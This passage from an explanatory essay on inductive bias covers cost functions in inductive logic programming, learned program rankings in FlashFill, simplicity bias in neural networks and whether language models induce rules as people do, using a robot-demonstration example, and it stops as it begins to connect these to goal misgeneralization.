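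An ILP system also tests every rule together with its background knowledge, so that knowledge is guaranteed to have a role. Training a network on documents doesn't guarantee that the network will act on what it learned from them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the intended traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. An ILP system's background knowledge also stays the same however many examples follow, whereas later training changes the weights that store what a network learned from documents. When OpenAI compared models trained on aligned and misaligned documents, the only consistent difference it could detect after reinforcement learning was on questions close to the documents.

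## Preferring the smallest or most compressive program

A vocabulary determines which rules the robot can express, but several of those rules may still fit the demonstrations. Recent ILP systems use a cost function to score hypotheses and return one with the lowest score. The common cost functions use three counts: false negatives (positive examples that a hypothesis misses), false positives (negative examples that it covers), and size (the number of literals, including the heads of the rules).

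### Seven cost functions

Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, compare seven standard ways of combining these counts:

| Cost function | Minimises first | Then | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | all errors | | |
| ErrorSize | all errors | size | |
| FnFp | false negatives | false positives | |
| FnFpSize | false negatives | false positives | size |
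| FpFn | false positives | false negatives | |
| FpFnSize | false positives | false negatives | size |
| MDL | all errors plus size | | |

A later column matters only when hypotheses tie on the earlier ones. Putting false negatives first suits tasks like detecting a disease, where a missed case is harmful, while spam filters are better served by putting false positives first.

The last row is a simple version of the minimum description length principle, which asks for the hypothesis *h* that minimises

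*L*(*h*) + *L*(*E* | *h*),

the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the examples *E* encoded with its help. Anyone who has the hypothesis needs only a list of its exceptions to recover the correct labels. The MDL cost therefore uses the number of literals for the first length and the number of errors for the second.

One mistake by the robot's teacher is enough to separate these cost functions. Suppose there are ten scenes with three objects each. In nine, the teacher takes the yellow coin at the right-hand end. In the tenth, the teacher takes a grey stone by mistake and leaves the coin. The robot's vocabulary is still `coin`, `yellow` and `rightmost`.

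| Hypothesis | False negatives | False positives | Size | MDL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule at all | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| `pick(X).` | 0 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Any one of the three conditions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All three conditions | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Under FnFp, the robot's rule must cover the stone. Only `pick(X).` does, so the robot takes everything. Under FpFn, the rule must not cover the coin left behind, so the robot learns no rule and takes nothing. Under Error, ErrorSize and MDL, the robot keeps a sensible rule despite its two errors.

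Without the mistake, all seven rules from the robot's table have no errors, so Error, FnFp and FpFn score them equally. Adding size narrows the choice to `coin`, `yellow` and `rightmost`. MDL selects the same three, but only from the third demonstration on. Its total counts one error per demonstration if there is no rule, and always two literals for a one-condition rule. Learning nothing therefore has the lower total after one demonstration and an equal total after two.

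When the coin lies on the left and the stone on the right, a robot that minimises only errors and picks at random among tied rules takes the coin with probability 3/7, takes the stone with probability 1/7, and otherwise does nothing. If it also prefers smaller programs, as a second criterion, it takes the coin with probability 2/3 and the stone with probability 1/3. This preference makes the robot more likely to take the coin, as the person wants, but also more than twice as likely to take the stone.

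### How Popper finds an optimal program

To return the best hypothesis, a system has to search a very large space exhaustively. Cropper and Morel (2020) give a formula for the size of this space in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. With ten two-place predicates, three variables and up to four conditions per rule, there are about 24 million ways to write one rule and about 290 trillion to write two, although many of these are duplicates.

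The Popper system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. Whenever the examples refute a program its solver proposes, the system adds constraints that rule out related programs.

In Cropper and Morel's worked example, Popper learns to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are "a" for "laura" and "e" for "penelope", and the negative examples are "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james". There are nine candidate programs.

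1. Popper tries "the first letter", which fits neither positive example. It discards every version of this rule with extra conditions. Because the rule covers no positive example at all, Popper also discards larger non-recursive programs that contain it.
2. It tries "the second letter", `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).` This fits both positive examples but also gives "m" for "emma". Popper discards every program that adds further rules to it.
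3. It tries "the first letter of the reversed word", `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B).` This fits all four examples, so Popper returns it.

The two positive examples fit both the second-letter rule and the last-letter rule, because the second letter of "laura" and "penelope" is the same as the last. Both rules have three literals, and only "emma" distinguishes them. Without that example, Popper would have stopped at the second step, and the resulting program would give "o" as the last letter of "john".

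The proof that Popper's answer is optimal uses subsumption. A program that subsumes another also entails everything the other entails. So if a program covers a negative example, every generalization of it does too, and if a program misses a positive example, so does every specialization. Discarding these programs never removes a solution. The third kind of constraint removes some solutions, but never the smallest, because deleting a rule that covers no positive example from a non-recursive program leaves a shorter program that fits equally well. Popper also exhausts each program size before moving to the next, so the first program that passes is a smallest one. The proof assumes that every candidate program terminates, and in practice Popper enforces a time limit.

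In the robot example, all three one-condition rules are optimal, so Popper returns whichever one the solver generates first. Whether the robot goes for coins or the right-hand end then depends on the solver's internal order, which has nothing to do with the person. A modified version could have the solver generate the other programs of the same size and show the user all three.

Later versions add a step that combines small programs, each of which covers some of the positive examples, into a larger one. Once they have a solution, they look only for smaller ones, so among solutions of the same size they still keep the first one found.

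According to *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), Popper tests smaller programs first partly because they rule out more of the remaining candidates when they fail. That would be a good reason to start with short rules even if they were no more likely to be true.

### Mistakes and rare cases

The original Popper could not handle mistakes in the examples. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021) introduced a version that can. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) introduced another, which minimises description length and tolerates moderate noise. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) describes using Popper to learn a table of rules for checking a language model's reasoning steps.

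MDL tolerates mistakes because it adds a literal only when doing so corrects more than one error. That also makes it slow to learn from rare cases. Suppose the person wants yellow coins, wherever they lie. The scenes include many yellow keys but only one brown coin, and the person leaves them all. "Take coins" has two literals and one error, while "take yellow coins" has three literals and no errors, so both have a description length of 3. However many other scenes there are, the two rules stay tied until a second brown coin appears.

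ErrorSize chooses "take yellow coins" after the first brown coin. That choice is wrong if the person wanted all the coins and overlooked that one. One unusual scene isn't enough for the learner to tell an oversight from an important exception, so how it treats the scene depends on the cost function.

### Comparing the cost functions

Earlier studies compared cost functions inside learners that build a hypothesis step by step and may miss the best one. A poor result could come from either the cost function or the search. Hocquette and Cropper avoided this problem by extending Popper to support all seven cost functions and setting no time limit, so every program it returned was optimal.

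They used more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, chess endgames, visual puzzles, spreadsheet text and the grid games from Silver and colleagues' work on imitation. They ran each task three times and averaged the results within each domain, because four of the domains contain most of the tasks. The three best cost functions were these:

| Cost function | Average accuracy | Domains where it ranked first (including ties) | Domains where it ranked in the top three |
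|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 88% | 7 | 16 |
| ErrorSize | 87% | 15 | 20 |
| MDL | 83% | 10 | 15 |

Each of these three differed significantly in accuracy from the four cost functions that treat false positives and false negatives separately. No cost function was best on every task. Error and ErrorSize reached 100% accuracy on a task about recognising even numbers, where MDL reached 85%, but MDL was the best on data about Alzheimer's drugs, with 71%.

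Plain accuracy somewhat overstates MDL's performance, because many of the domains have far more negative than positive examples, so a program that covers almost nothing can score well. On balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative examples, MDL came last of the seven.

The best cost function depended on the number of positive training examples. With fewer than ten, MDL did significantly worse than the others, and it learned nothing on a task about satellite faults. With more than 100, it did best. Below 100, the two cost functions that minimize false negatives first were the most accurate. They tend to produce broad rules, which helps when the few positive examples show only a small part of what the rule should cover.

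A task about a university computer science department shows how MDL can fail. ErrorSize found a rule with five literals that covers five positive and two negative examples. The rule makes three fewer errors than learning nothing but adds five literals, so MDL rejects it.

That result depends on counting one error the same as one literal. The task has almost 25,000 examples, so identifying one exception takes about 15 bits. A literal takes fewer than four bits to pick one of the 12 available predicates, plus a few more for its variables. A cost function that measured both in bits would probably have kept the rule. Hocquette and Cropper note that their encoding is one of several possible, and Sharma and colleagues replaced it with message lengths in their learner.

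### Does minimising size help?

Comparing Error with ErrorSize isolates the effect of preferring small programs. Their accuracies were almost perfectly correlated across domains. In many domains the preference made no difference, because the extra conditions in the longer programs were redundant. The preference lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on the Alzheimer's data and raised it by 1 point on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of pieces. The effect was statistically significant on synthetic data but not on real-world data.

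Hocquette and Cropper suggest that designers of synthetic tasks often build in simple rules, so a preference for simple rules suits those tasks. Preferring small programs also helped on the spreadsheet tasks, by 2 points, even though those tasks come from real users. But many of them need recursion, and a preference for short programs favours recursive programs.

The study measures ordinary generalization. Where a dataset had no predefined test set, Hocquette and Cropper split its examples at random, so any coincidence in the training examples would usually hold in the test examples too. If they had split the robot's scenes this way, every test scene would have had a yellow coin on the right, and all seven rules would have scored 100%. An average accuracy of 88% therefore doesn't show how often a cost function picks the intended rule over a spurious one when the two later make different predictions.

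### Learning a ranking from other people's tasks

The same choice among fitting programs is harder in programming by example, because users want to give only one or two examples. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, fills in a column after the user has typed an entry or two. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017) reports that Microsoft refused to release FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from a single example. The number of programs that fit the examples can be on the order of 10¹⁰⁰.

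Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, show where such numbers come from. A user has a column of first names and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". The "r" in "Mr." could be a fixed letter, or the program could copy it from the name. FlashFill finds more than 1,000 ways to copy the "r" and more than 10,000 ways to copy "Roger", so more than ten million programs fit the example. One of them produces the "r" by lowercasing the first letter of the name, so it turns "Simon" in the next row into "Ms. Simon".

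A general preference for fixed letters would solve this case but cause errors in others. Another user types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser". The program should copy the "M" from the name, since a fixed "M" would turn Louis Johnson into "M.Johnson". A third user wants the city from each address and types "Cambridge". Both "the third word" and "the text between the commas" fit, but in the next row the third word is only "Los", while the text between the commas is "Los Angeles".

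FlashFill originally chose the smallest and simplest program. Singh and Gulwani replaced this with a ranking learned from other tasks, in three steps:

1. They collected tasks from the Excel team and from help forums, with five examples for each.
2. For each example, they found all the programs that fit it. A program that also fitted the task's other four examples counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect.
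3. They described each program by features, such as whether a piece of text is fixed and how long it is, and adjusted the weights of these features until a correct program ranked above all the incorrect ones as often as possible.

The learned ranking only has to put one correct program at the top, because all the correct programs give the same results on the task's examples. On tasks outside the training set, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.49. In one test with 123 tasks, one example was enough for the learned ranking on 91 of them. The smallest-program rule never succeeded with one example, and for 72 tasks it found no correct program.

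This is a large improvement over minimising size, and it comes from information about what people usually mean. For the robot, the equivalent would be a collection of earlier tasks varied enough to show which rule each person had in mind. If people chose by kind of object in 90 of 100 such tasks and by position in the other 10, the learned ranking would favour `coin` by about 9 to 1. It would still be wrong for someone who wants the rightmost object.

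The training labels can also be wrong, because a program counts as correct if it fits all five examples, even if it relies on a coincidence they share. If the same coincidence is common across tasks, the ranking learns to prefer programs that rely on it.

### Judging programs by what they do

A system that learns which programs look natural can still choose the wrong one. In an example from *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, the user gives "Dr. Rebecca" as the output for "Rebecca", and the system turns "Oliver" into "Do. Oliver". Its ranking favoured programs with few fixed letters and programs that copy the beginning of the input, and here both preferences led to the wrong program. A ranking learned from the structure of programs made the same error.

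The researchers therefore added two kinds of evidence about a program's behaviour. The first is the steps it takes. The wrong program copies the whole name and then copies its first letter again, which intended programs seldom do. The second is its results on the rows that the user hasn't filled in. Intended programs usually produce results of one type, such as all dates or all first names, so a result of a different type suggests that the program is wrong.

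They tested the method on 447 tasks that transform text and 488 that extract it. A task counted as solved only if every result was right.

| Ranking | Transforming text | Extracting text |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the top candidates | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Existing ranking, tuned by hand on these tasks | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Learned from program structure | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Learned from results | 66.5% | 68.2% |
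| Learned from all the evidence | 83.5% | 69.2% |

The figures for learned rankings are for tasks outside their training sets. In both areas, a program's results were a better guide than its structure.

The robot could use the same approach if it had pictures of the tables it will face later, even without demonstrations on them. If the coins' positions vary across those tables, the coin rule would always pick a coin, while the rightmost rule would pick a stone on one table and a key or a cup on another. A preference for uniform results would then favour the coin rule, even though the demonstrations and the lengths of the rules do not. The robot could also see from the pictures that the two rules pick different objects, which it could not learn from the original recordings. But this preference assumes that people want uniform results, and someone clearing a table from right to left would want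 mixed ones.

### Are shorter rules likelier to be true?

In 1999, Pedro Domingos distinguished two meanings of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The first, which few people dispute, is that if two hypotheses will be equally accurate on new cases, the simpler one is better because it is easier to read and use. The second, stronger claim is that if two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably be more accurate on new cases. Hocquette and Cropper, summarizing the debate, call this second claim generally incorrect.

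One argument for the stronger claim is that there are few short rules. At most 1,024 rules take exactly 10 bits to write, so it would be surprising if a bad one happened to fit a lot of data. After 100 examples, the bound from Blumer and colleagues on such a rule's error is 10%, the same as for the 1,024 conjunctions of ten features. For 50-bit rules, the bound is 38%.

The calculation uses the number of rules but not their length. Any list of 1,024 rules gives the same 10%, however long the rules are, provided the list was fixed before seeing the data. Zahálka and Železný reached a similar conclusion in 2011, when they traced overfitting to the number of hypotheses a learner tests rather than their complexity. Limiting length is a convenient way to fix a small list in advance, but the argument is no reason to expect the true rule to be on it.

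Another argument for preferring shorter rules is that probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 rules can each have a prior probability of 0.1% or more. Since there are infinitely many rules and only finitely many of any given length, all sufficiently long rules must be improbable. This is correct, but it doesn't determine the length at which prior probabilities must start to fall, so a learner can, without contradiction, give a rule with three conditions a higher prior than any rule with one.

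Experiments haven't consistently favoured simplicity either. Murphy and Pazzani found in 1993 that among decision trees that fit the training data perfectly, slightly larger ones often predicted better than the smallest. Esmeir and Markovitch later found support for Occam's razor, also with decision trees. Schaffer argued in 1993 that a preference for simplicity is a bias like any other, which helps when it suits the problem. The difference between the results on synthetic and real data in Hocquette and Cropper's study fits this view.

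A better argument for preferring short programs when learning from demonstrations is that a person chose the intended rule, and people usually have in mind tasks they could describe in a few words. An extremely long rule is therefore unlikely, at least if the robot's vocabulary resembles the person's, since a rule's length depends on the vocabulary. This argument is a good reason to reject a program that lists every coin by name, but not to prefer `coin` to `rightmost`.

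People also leave out conditions that they take for granted. Suppose the person takes only coins that nobody is using, and that nobody was using any of the objects in the recordings. The intended rule is then

`pick(X) :- coin(X), unattended(X).`

The second condition, `unattended`, excludes nothing in the recordings, so every cost function that minimises size removes it. Even if the robot happens to settle on `coin`, it will take a coin that somebody is about to put in a parking meter. The least general generalization would keep `unattended`, but also `yellow` and `rightmost`.

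## Simplicity bias in neural networks

Popper returns small programs because its designers included program size in the cost function. Neural network training usually has no such term. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) step by step to lower the loss on the training data. Even so, networks tend to fit their data with simple functions when more complicated ones would fit equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias. If this bias works like a preference for short descriptions, researchers should be able to predict when a network will learn a spurious rule and how much data it needs to drop it.

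### When a longer rule pays for itself

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this prediction for networks that learn to label inputs. The total cost of a rule *p* on *N* training examples is

*L*(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule in bits and the sum is the length of the correct labels *y* encoded with its help. Unlike in the MDL cost for logic programs, an error costs more bits the more confident the rule was.

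On average, each label costs *H* + *D*(*p*) bits. *H* is the cost that no rule can avoid, because the labels may be partly random. *D*(*p*) is the excess caused by the rule's own shortcomings (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's). Since *H* is the same for every rule, the learner in effect minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*).

Plotted against *N*, each rule's cost is a straight line that starts at *L* and rises by *D* per example. Suppose a spurious rule is short but inaccurate and a robust rule, one that keeps working under new conditions, is longer but more accurate. The spurious rule's line starts lower and rises faster. Setting the two costs equal gives the number of examples at which they cross:

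*N*\* = (*L*_robust − *L*_spurious) / (*D*_spurious − *D*_robust).

If the robust rule takes 1,000 bits, the spurious rule takes 200, and the robust rule saves 0.4 bits per example, then *N*\* = 800/0.4 = 2,000. The robust rule has the shorter total description length only with more than 2,000 examples. The same formula applies to behaviour cloning, with demonstrated actions in place of labels.

The gap in the denominator comes from examples that the spurious rule gets wrong. Suppose the robust rule makes no errors and the spurious rule fails at random in a fixed share of examples. With the same two lengths, the switch then comes at these points:

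| Share of examples that contradict the spurious rule | Gap in bits per example | *N*\* | Contradicting examples by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.40 | 2,000 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 70,000 | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |

When exceptions are 80 times rarer, the learner needs 35 times as much data but about half as many exceptions. Each rare exception is stronger evidence against the spurious rule because the rule gives it a lower probability.

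The last row describes the robot's choice between the coin rule and the rightmost rule. The two lines are parallel, so whichever rule is shorter for the network has the shorter total description after any number of demonstrations.

In a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the class. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, regularization and combinations of several networks all gave the same result. However, the 2026 paper reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph, by treating the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as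 the most important features.

### Measuring length by speed of learning

To test the formula, researchers need a value for *L*, but a trained network doesn't come with a short written rule whose bits they could count. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding, which derives the length from how quickly a network learns.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs and the same training program. Only the sender has the labels.

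1. The sender transmits the first label, using the predictions of an untrained network to encode it.
2. Both train a network on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next label with that network's predictions. The label costs few bits if the network gave it a high probability.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has all the labels.

At the end, the receiver can train the final network without any further message. The transmitted bits have therefore paid for both the labels and the network. Subtracting what the labels would have cost with the final network from the start leaves the length of the network itself:

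*L* ≈ Σ [−log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + log₂ *p*_N(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)],

where *p*ᵢ is the network used for the *i*th label and *p*_N is the final one.

For example, suppose each label takes 1 bit to encode for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 400, and 0.1 bits after that. The feature's length is the excess over the final level, which is 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits. A feature that takes ten times as many examples at each stage has a length of 2,500 bits. A feature is "simple" in this sense if this kind of network learns it from few examples.

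Retraining after every label would take too long, so Marty and colleagues retrained only at exponentially growing dataset sizes. They measured one feature at a time by shuffling all the others, so that only that feature could help. They also included partly trained networks among the candidates, since a network may learn a digit's rough shape long before the details of handwriting.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

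The experiment used small images of handwritten digits, and the network had to classify each digit as low (below 5) or high (5 or above). The images came from two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape predicted it perfectly. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with a rule based on colour and none with a perfect rule based on shape. However, the network learns colour much faster. The theory predicts that the network will rely on colour when it has few examples and on shape when it has many.

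In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. A watermark, a column of 32 pixels at the right edge, identified each image's environment. Together, the watermark and the colour determined every label, including the flipped ones. But to use the watermark, the network had to memorise 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. The theory predicts that the network will rely on shape at first and on watermarks later.

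Marty and colleagues trained networks on datasets of many sizes. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and recording the loss of accuracy. Both switches occurred where the theory predicted. They then varied the noise in the features and the number of watermarks. Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. Networks abandoned the colour cue sooner when it was less reliable, as the formula implies, because lower reliability increases the gap in the denominator.

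In the second scenario, more data can make a network less robust. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a third rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.1 bits per example by using details peculiar to the training environments. Its total description becomes shorter than the robust rule's after 4,000/0.1 = 40,000 examples, so the robust rule has the shortest total description only between 2,000 and 40,000 examples. With less data the learner uses the crude shortcut, and with more it uses details that may be useless in other environments.

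The networks in this study were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the images measured 32 by 32 pixels. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features. It also predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

The high correlation also needs careful reading, because the researchers estimated the lengths by training the same kind of network that they then tested. They showed that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are available, but not that networks favour rules that are short in any other sense.

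The lengths depend on the learner, so they can change. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the robust rule, much as midtraining changes which generalization a language model tends to learn. If pretraining shortened the robust rule in the first example from 1,000 bits to 500, the learner would switch to it at 750 examples instead of 2,000. Pretraining that shortened the spurious rule would delay the switch.

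### Easy to learn and short to write

A rule can be short in a logical language and still be hard for a network to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) studies parity rules, which check whether an odd number of bits in a fixed selection are 1. With 16 input bits, of which eight matter, there are 12,870 possible selections, so 14 bits are enough to specify the rule. A symbolic learner could identify it from few examples, because each random example contradicts about half of the wrong selections. After 24 examples, the chance that any wrong selection still fits is less than one in a thousand. The networks could learn the rule reliably from 8,000 examples. With 22 input bits, specifying a rule takes only about six more bits, but the simpler of the paper's two network types needed ten times as much data.

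Parity is hard for networks to learn because gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a partly correct selection of the relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance. For the same reason, the number of literals would be a poor guide to which of the robot's rules a network learns first. `rightmost(X)` and `coin(X)` are one literal each, but a network that works from camera images has to learn to recognise both, and one may take far more examples than the other.

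Paren notes that researchers have defined "simple" in many ways, including by the number of parameters a model needs and the length of the shortest program that computes the function. He expects most of these measures to agree on ordinary data. To avoid choosing among them, he uses Hermann and colleagues' term "availability" for how easily a network learns a feature.

In one of his experiments, the data contained two parity features. One predicted the label 85% of the time, and the other varied in size and reliability. With 80,000 or more examples, both types of network used the better feature in every case, which agrees with the crossover account. In another experiment, five easy features each predicted the label 60% of the time and a sixth predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but usually failed to use the sixth feature when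 it involved ten or more bits.

### Where gradient descent departs from compression

An ideal description-length learner always finds the rule that gives the shortest description of the data, however hard the search. Gradient descent may run out of training steps before finding it. Paren trained transformers on an 18-bit parity rule for a fixed number of steps. Accuracy on new cases was 76% with 8,000 training examples but 50%, no better than guessing, with 80,000. The larger dataset slowed training so much that the network couldn't fit even the training examples. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the network trained on 80,000 examples reached 100%. The drop therefore came from too few training steps, not from a change in which rule gave the shortest description.

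Training can also move a network away from a short, exact solution it already has. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with networks that solved a task perfectly, such as predicting the next symbol in a string of matched brackets, and kept optimising them. When the objective was description length, the bracket network stayed at 113 bits and its test loss stayed within 0.1% of the optimum. With the common L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, the network grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss rose to 10.7% above the optimum.

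The L2 and description-length penalties differ because a small number can take many digits to write. The L2 penalty is smaller for a weight of 0.02234 than for 0.1, but the description-length penalty is larger, because 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 as a fraction and 0.1 is just 1/10. A network can therefore store a lot of accidental detail in small but very precise weights.

Those results came from a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes networks and keeps the best ones. Gradient descent can't minimise this description length directly, because the number of bits doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Abudy and colleagues therefore tested gradient descent only with standard penalties or none. Gradient descent moved the networks away from the perfect solutions and made their predictions worse on all three languages they tried.

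This finding is compatible with Marty and colleagues' because the two teams asked different questions. A network may choose between colour and shape roughly as the compression account predicts but still represent the chosen rule inexactly and inefficiently.

### Tasks where the bias hurts

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias directly to see which tasks benefit from it. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its input. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU. The researchers used a program to search for the activation function that generalised best on each task.

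For image classification, the search for activation functions found little improvement, and when it started from ReLU, it ended with something very similar. But when networks had to predict a digit's value as a number from the same images, instead of choosing one of ten classes, new activation functions that produced more complex functions did clearly better.

Standard networks also generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and learned activation functions closed this gap. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, may change the answer abruptly, and networks biased towards smooth functions have trouble learning such jumps. Simple functions still worked better on some of these datasets. In tests with shortcuts, changing the activation function changed which features of the same images the networks used, so a network's design can affect which rule it learns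 when several fit the data.

Errors in the inputs cause another problem. Suppose the robot should take only objects that are coins, yellow and rightmost, but its sensors misread each feature one time in four. If all combinations of these features are equally common, an object that appears to have all three really has them with probability 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction from the faulty records is therefore that the robot should take nothing. That rule is simpler than the intended one, but it is wrong once the sensors work.

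In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind in transformers. They measured a function's complexity by its sensitivity, which is how often changing a single input bit changes the output, added up over all the bits. For random functions of a few bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs was rarely more sensitive than the true function and often less so. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but typically failed to learn the true function. The transformers learned parity and some majority rules, for which the best predictor is the same with or without noise. LSTMs, an older type of network with a weaker simplicity bias, also failed on the random functions, so weakening the bias is not enough by itself to prevent the failure.

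The best strength of the bias can differ even between two kinds of robustness. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the simplicity bias of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while those with a weaker bias did better against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Their measure of simplicity compares a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, so it isn't interchangeable with Peters and colleagues' measure or with a length in bits.

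### Why the bias needs its own justification

Many researchers cite simplicity bias to explain why networks predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that this explanation has a gap.

Classical learning theory, including the bound from Blumer and colleagues, guarantees good predictions only for learners that choose from a sufficiently limited class of rules. Modern networks don't meet this condition. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Yet the same networks predict well on new images when they are trained on the real labels.

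The usual reply is that, among all the functions that fit, training selects a simple one. This appeals to the simplicity of an individual function instead of the simplicity of a class, and a class of simple functions need not be simple. Each function sin(α*x*) looks simple because it has only one adjustable number, α. But the class is unlimited in the classical sense, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every pattern of positive and negative signs is produced by some value of α. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions.

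Some newer bounds do apply to single networks, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are also probable under a prior chosen in advance. Someone still has to explain why that prior suits the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three kinds of answer:

- The world itself is simple. They find this too sweeping to explain much.
- People collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This may be true of curated image collections but is less convincing for text gathered from the internet.
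- Simplicity suits particular tasks, for reasons that researchers have to find case by case.

The results of Teney and colleagues fit the third answer best. For the robot, the question would be whether demonstrators tend to have in mind rules that its network learns quickly, which training does not guarantee.

### Do language models find the rules that people find?

If a learner shared its teacher's preferences among rules, a few demonstrations might be enough even when many rules fit them. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared language models with people on a task that allows a direct test of whether they share such preferences. A hidden rule about size, colour and shape determines which objects a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" applies to. The learner sees a set of one to five objects, guesses which are wudsy, sees the correct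 answers and goes on to the next set. There were 112 rules and about 75 objects for each. The human data came from an earlier study with about 22 people per rule.

On the last quarter of the objects, people were right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4 81.3%, and the much smaller Gemma-7B 84.0%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. They compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian program that searches for rules in a logical language and that earlier researchers had fitted to people's answers. Thirty-four of the rules need only "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also require comparing an object with the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

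| | Accuracy, 34 rules | Right rule at the end | Accuracy, 78 rules | Right rule at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | unknown | 79% | unknown |
| GPT-4, stating its rule | 93% | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| Bayesian program | 99% | 82% | 88% | 23% |

On the first group of rules, GPT-4 was as accurate as people but ended with the right rule less than half the time. Its stated rules agreed with 96% of its own answers, so it wasn't just describing its rule badly. When the right rule was "blue and a circle", for example, it ended with "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the objects seen so far. The two rules disagree about small blue circles and large blue triangles. GPT-4's rules also tended to be long lists of features, while the Bayesian program found shorter ones.

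Nobody knows how often people in the earlier study had the right rule, because their descriptions were too vague to score. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also add conditions as new examples arrive instead of looking for the shortest rule. If so, a learner that minimises rule length would differ systematically from its human teachers.

After training on people's answers, Gemma-7B accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects. Training on the correct answers instead made the model more accurate, but it then accounted for only 57.6%. The closer match extended to 20 rules left out of the training, but not to rules about which colour was in the majority, a concept that none of the training rules used. A model can therefore learn something like people's preferences among rules from examples of their answers, at least for rules built from familiar concepts.

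*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether language models find the simplest explanation. Each question describes an invented hierarchy of kinds, with some facts missing, and asks for hypotheses that explain a list of observations. In an illustration with real animals, the observations are that certain rats and squirrels are mammals, and the hierarchy states that rats and squirrels are rodents. The single hypothesis "all rodents are mammals" explains every observation, and is simpler than the two hypotheses "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", which together explain the same observations.

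All the models in the main comparison were over 80% accurate when one fact was missing and the hierarchy had a single level. When several facts were missing, adding a second level reduced most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, did better. On small hierarchies they often explained nearly all the observations, but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

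This benchmark counts the broad hypothesis as correct because it is the fact the researchers removed. Someone who had seen only rats and squirrels might reasonably prefer the two narrower hypotheses, which make no claim about mice. The least general generalization is cautious in the same way, so a low simplicity score can reflect a preference for a different rule that fits, as well as a failure of reasoning.

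## From learned rules to learned goals

Goal misgeneralization concerns goals, but the results so far concern rules. An argument that connects the two needs five premises:

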